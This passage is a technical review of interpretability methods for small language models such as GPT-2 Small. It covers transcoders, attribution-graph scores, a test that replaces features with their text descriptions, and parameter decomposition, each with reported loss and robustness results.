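*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes software for training these transcoders and reports results for GPT-2. Its GPT-2 transcoder has 24,576 features at each layer, or nearly 295,000 in all. By the paper's formula, it needs about 1.5 billion parameters, about 26 times as many as the MLP layers it imitates. On average, only 10.0 features are active per token, though the paper doesn't specify whether this counts one layer or all twelve.

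The transcoder explains 75% of the variance in the MLP layers' outputs. Explained variance is

1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the MLP output)

A transcoder that always predicted the average output would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. During training, the score peaked early and then fell as the penalty reduced the number of active features. A weaker penalty would therefore have made the transcoder more accurate but left more features active on each token.

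Explained variance doesn't measure how well GPT-2 would predict text with the transcoder in place. The predictions might hardly change if the unexplained 25% of the variance has little influence on the logits, but they could become much worse if it has a lot. Draye and colleagues don't report the altered model's loss.

They do give two scores for the graphs that researchers draw from these transcoders. An attribution graph covers one prompt and shows how the input tokens activate features, how these activate later features, and how the last ones change the logits. It also includes an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP layer. Draye and colleagues don't define the scores, but in work on attribution graphs they usually have these meanings:

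- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the input tokens through features. The remaining influence starts at an error node.
- The completeness score is the share of the input to each node that comes from features or tokens and not from errors, averaged over the graph with more weight on influential nodes.

Draye and colleagues report scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B together. Completeness is higher because it measures each step separately, whereas an error anywhere along a route lowers the replacement score. If 95% of every node's input came from features or tokens and every route had four steps, the replacement score would be 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. One GPT-2 graph, for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", has a replacement score of 0.77.

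The replacement score is the share of influence that the graph attributes to features. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the features alone would make 80% of the model's predictions correctly, or recover 80% of its loss. The graph keeps the errors as nodes, so its output matches the real model's whatever the score. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone understands the features. Draye and colleagues tried training a transcoder to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable.

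### The missing part of attention

Transcoders imitate only MLP layers, and attribution graphs usually take the attention heads from the original model. Researchers run the model on the prompt, record how much weight each head gives to each earlier token, and hold those weights fixed while they calculate the connections between features. If A_ts is the weight that a head gives from position t to an earlier position s, the head's contribution to a later feature j is

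A_ts · (e_jᵀ · W_OV · x_s)

The graph can break x_s down into features, which explains what the head copies. But it treats A_ts as a given number, so it can't explain why the head attended to s.

Fixing the attention weights omits the most important step in many of GPT-2 Small's circuits. In the name task, the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, which makes them attend to "Mary" instead of "John". A graph with fixed weights would show the name movers copying "Mary" but not how the repeated "John" led to that choice. Induction heads also find the word to copy by matching queries with keys, so a graph could get a replacement score of 1 on repeated text and still leave out the matching.

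Dunefsky et al. and Draye et al. both acknowledge this limitation and leave attention to future work. It affects the year task less, since much of the comparison happens in the MLP layers. Draye et al. list a 2025 replication of the greater-than mechanism among the few applications of cross-layer transcoders.

### Replacing features with their descriptions

A replacement model made of features still computes each feature with numbers that no one reads. When people claim to understand a feature, they usually rely on a short written label, such as "Polish surnames". Paulo and Belrose tested whether such labels contain enough information to replace those numbers.

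One study trained a transcoder with 32,768 features to replace the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. The transcoder kept the 32 most active features for each token and also had a direct linear path from input to output, which made it more accurate. Even so, with this one MLP replaced, the model predicted only about as well as a version of it trained on 25% of the data. The researchers didn't try replacing every MLP because they expected this to make the model unusable.

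The test of the labels ran as follows:

1. A language model wrote a description of each feature after reading texts that activated it.
2. Llama 3 8B read a description and a new text, and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token.
3. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings so that each feature had roughly the same range and frequency of activations as the real one.
4. They kept the 32 highest predictions, put them into the transcoder in place of the real activations, and ran Pythia-160M with the result.

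When Paulo and Belrose replaced every feature with a prediction from its description, the model's loss matched that of a version given 10–15% of the training. Removing the layer's output gave a similar loss. The descriptions therefore preserved almost none of what this MLP layer contributes to prediction, although many described a recognisable pattern. When the researchers replaced only a random subset of the features, the loss was worse than if they had set those features to zero. Without the rescaling in step 3, the model did about as badly as one that had barely been trained.

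False alarms were the main problem. A token activates only 32 of 32,768 features, so a predictor that wrongly activated 1% of the inactive ones would add more than 300. On average, Llama recognised an inactive feature only about 80% of the time, which implies more than 6,000 false alarms per token. Rescaling removes most of these but also removes many correct predictions. Descriptions usually leave out what does not activate a feature. For example, "words about time" may describe the texts that activate a feature most strongly, but it also covers thousands of other words about time that don't activate it.

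Despite this result, the features may be explainable. Llama 3 8B may have applied some good descriptions badly, and Paulo and Belrose found that descriptions that scored higher on a separate test also gave more accurate predictions. They expected more calibration data to help too, but 10,000 prompts had already required 327 million predictions. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat the number of labelled features as a measure of how much of the model has been explained.

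### Splitting the weights

Features describe what information is present in the model, but the model's weights do the computing. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights themselves into simple pieces. It writes each weight matrix W as approximately

W ≈ Σ_c u_c · v_cᵀ

Each piece of a matrix reads a single direction v_c from the input x and writes a single direction u_c, adding (v_c · x) · u_c to the matrix's output. Any matrix can be split into such pieces in countless ways. Researchers look for a split that lets them remove all but a few pieces for each input without changing the model's output.

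*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied one such method, stochastic parameter decomposition, to GPT-2 Small. A separate network estimates an importance between 0 and 1 for each piece of the model on each token. During training, each piece runs at a random strength between its importance and 1, and the predictions have to stay close to the original model's. A piece with an importance of 0 can therefore run at any strength without changing the predictions much, while one with an importance of 1 must always run at full strength.

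They used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and scored the prediction of the last word. The decomposition needed 96 pieces, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size. Two pieces in the first MLP layer were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one was active only on "Woods". Suppressing the corresponding directions in the original model made the right sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on the other. After the edit, the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. This suggests that the model handles the link from athlete to sport separately from the link from sport to athlete.

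A decomposition trained on so little text can also match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. GPT-2 Small needs few of its weights for two sentences, so training can reshape the unused pieces into a new, smaller mechanism that produces the same answers. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by often replacing only some of the layers, so that each piece had to work alongside the original weights. Their result is evidence about where the model gets two facts from, but we can't infer from the 99% how it handles other text.

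### A small model decomposed on ordinary text

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole language model and measured its loss. They used a model they had trained on The Pile rather than GPT-2 Small. Its residual stream and MLP layers have the same widths as GPT-2 Small's, but it has four layers instead of twelve and 28 million parameters outside the embeddings instead of 85 million. They split all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices into pieces, but not the embeddings. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average token needed 205 of them, or 2.1%.

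As well as testing random strengths, Bushnaq and colleagues apply a stricter test: they search for the combination of strengths that does the most damage and train the decomposition to withstand it. Suppose piece A raises the logit for "tea" and piece B lowers it by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so both could seem unimportant in a lenient test even though the model uses each of them. Random strengths might sometimes reveal this problem, but the search looks for such failures directly.

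The loss depends on what happens to the pieces that a token supposedly doesn't need:

| Pieces that run | Loss (nats) | Training compute at which the original had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

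The row for importance above 0 comes closest to measuring how well a small set of simple parts predicts ordinary text. With only those parts, the loss rises by 0.23 nats, and the typical probability of the true next token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. The higher loss corresponds to 11.8% of the training compute. On the more common measure, the loss recovered would be 97% relative to blind guessing, which is a lenient baseline.

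The decomposition is less robust than its training aims to make it. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 25.3 after 160, when the predictions had almost nothing in common with the original model's. Some pieces that seem unimportant evidently still matter in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness might not be desirable, but they say the decomposition is clearly not robust to the longer searches.

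They also replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders for comparison. When each method was trained in its usual way, parameter decomposition added less loss for a given number of active parts than either ordinary or cross-layer transcoders. This comparison favours parameter decomposition, which is trained on the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders are usually trained on the output of each layer. When all the methods had the same training goal, parameter decomposition was no longer clearly better.

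Unlike transcoders, the method also decomposes attention. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a piece in an attention layer typically spans several heads. For example, one group of pieces that attends to the previous token is spread across multiple heads. If GPT-2 Small is similar, describing circuits as lists of heads may misplace the boundaries between some of its mechanisms.

### All 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small

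*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extends parameter decomposition to all of GPT-2 Small except its embeddings. Each of the model's 12 layers has four attention matrices (queries, keys, values and outputs) and two MLP matrices, for a total of 72. The paper splits each matrix into 6,144 pieces, or 442,368 in total. On average, a token uses 32 pieces per matrix, or about 2,300 across the model.

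Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), ties each piece to a feature. A sparse autoencoder reads the residual stream, and piece c runs only when feature c is active. If g_c is 1 for an active feature and 0 otherwise, the matrix's output becomes

ŷ = Σ_c g_c · (v_c · x) · u_c

Training requires ŷ to match the original matrix's output and the features to reconstruct the residual stream. Because each matrix's decomposition is trained to match that matrix's output, not the final prediction, the method can handle larger models. But small errors in separate matrices could add up when all 72 run in decomposed form.

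To test whether the pieces are interpretable, Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small into 24,576 pieces. A language model saw four texts that activated a piece and one that activated a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 68% of the time for ASPD and 37% for the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, compared with 20% for guessing. The test shows that a piece's texts have something in common, but it doesn't require anyone to say what.

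Cao and colleagues then used the decomposition of all 72 matrices to study the name circuit. Because the decomposition includes the query and key matrices, it can help explain how attention patterns are computed, a question that frozen attention leaves open. In induction head 5.5, they found a query piece active on names and a key piece active on tokens that follow names. Removing both pieces from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern.

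They found similar pieces further along the circuit. One in the output of duplicate-token head 3.0 responds to repeated names and tokens, and one in the output of head 5.5 is related to induction. Both feed into value pieces in S-inhibition head 8.6 that respond more strongly to names and pronouns when these are repeated. Removing one query piece and one key piece from head 8.6 greatly reduced its attention to the second "John". The head's output pieces connect to the queries of the name movers and the negative name movers, as in the hand-traced circuit.

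This confirms several links in the circuit at a finer scale. Cao and colleagues trained the decomposition without any information about the circuit, but they knew from earlier work which heads to inspect and what to look for. Someone who started from the 442,368 pieces alone might not have found the same route. Some of the pieces are also less specific than the task requires. In head 5.5, for example, the researchers found a piece for a token that follows any name but not one for the token that follows "John". They only partly understand several other pieces.

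Outside the name task, they traced a connection within layer 7's MLP. A piece active in texts about television networks such as NBC, ABC and Fox feeds most strongly into another that is active in news-related text more generally. Circuits traced on fixed prompts miss this kind of everyday computation, but this is one selected example.

The main results in *Weights Read and Write Features* cover what individual pieces mean, how editing them affects the model, and these case studies. They don't include GPT-2 Small's loss on ordinary text with all 72 matrices replaced. The decomposition divides nearly all of the model's computation into pieces, but without that loss we can't tell how much of its predictive ability the model keeps when it uses only the 2,300 pieces active on a typical token.
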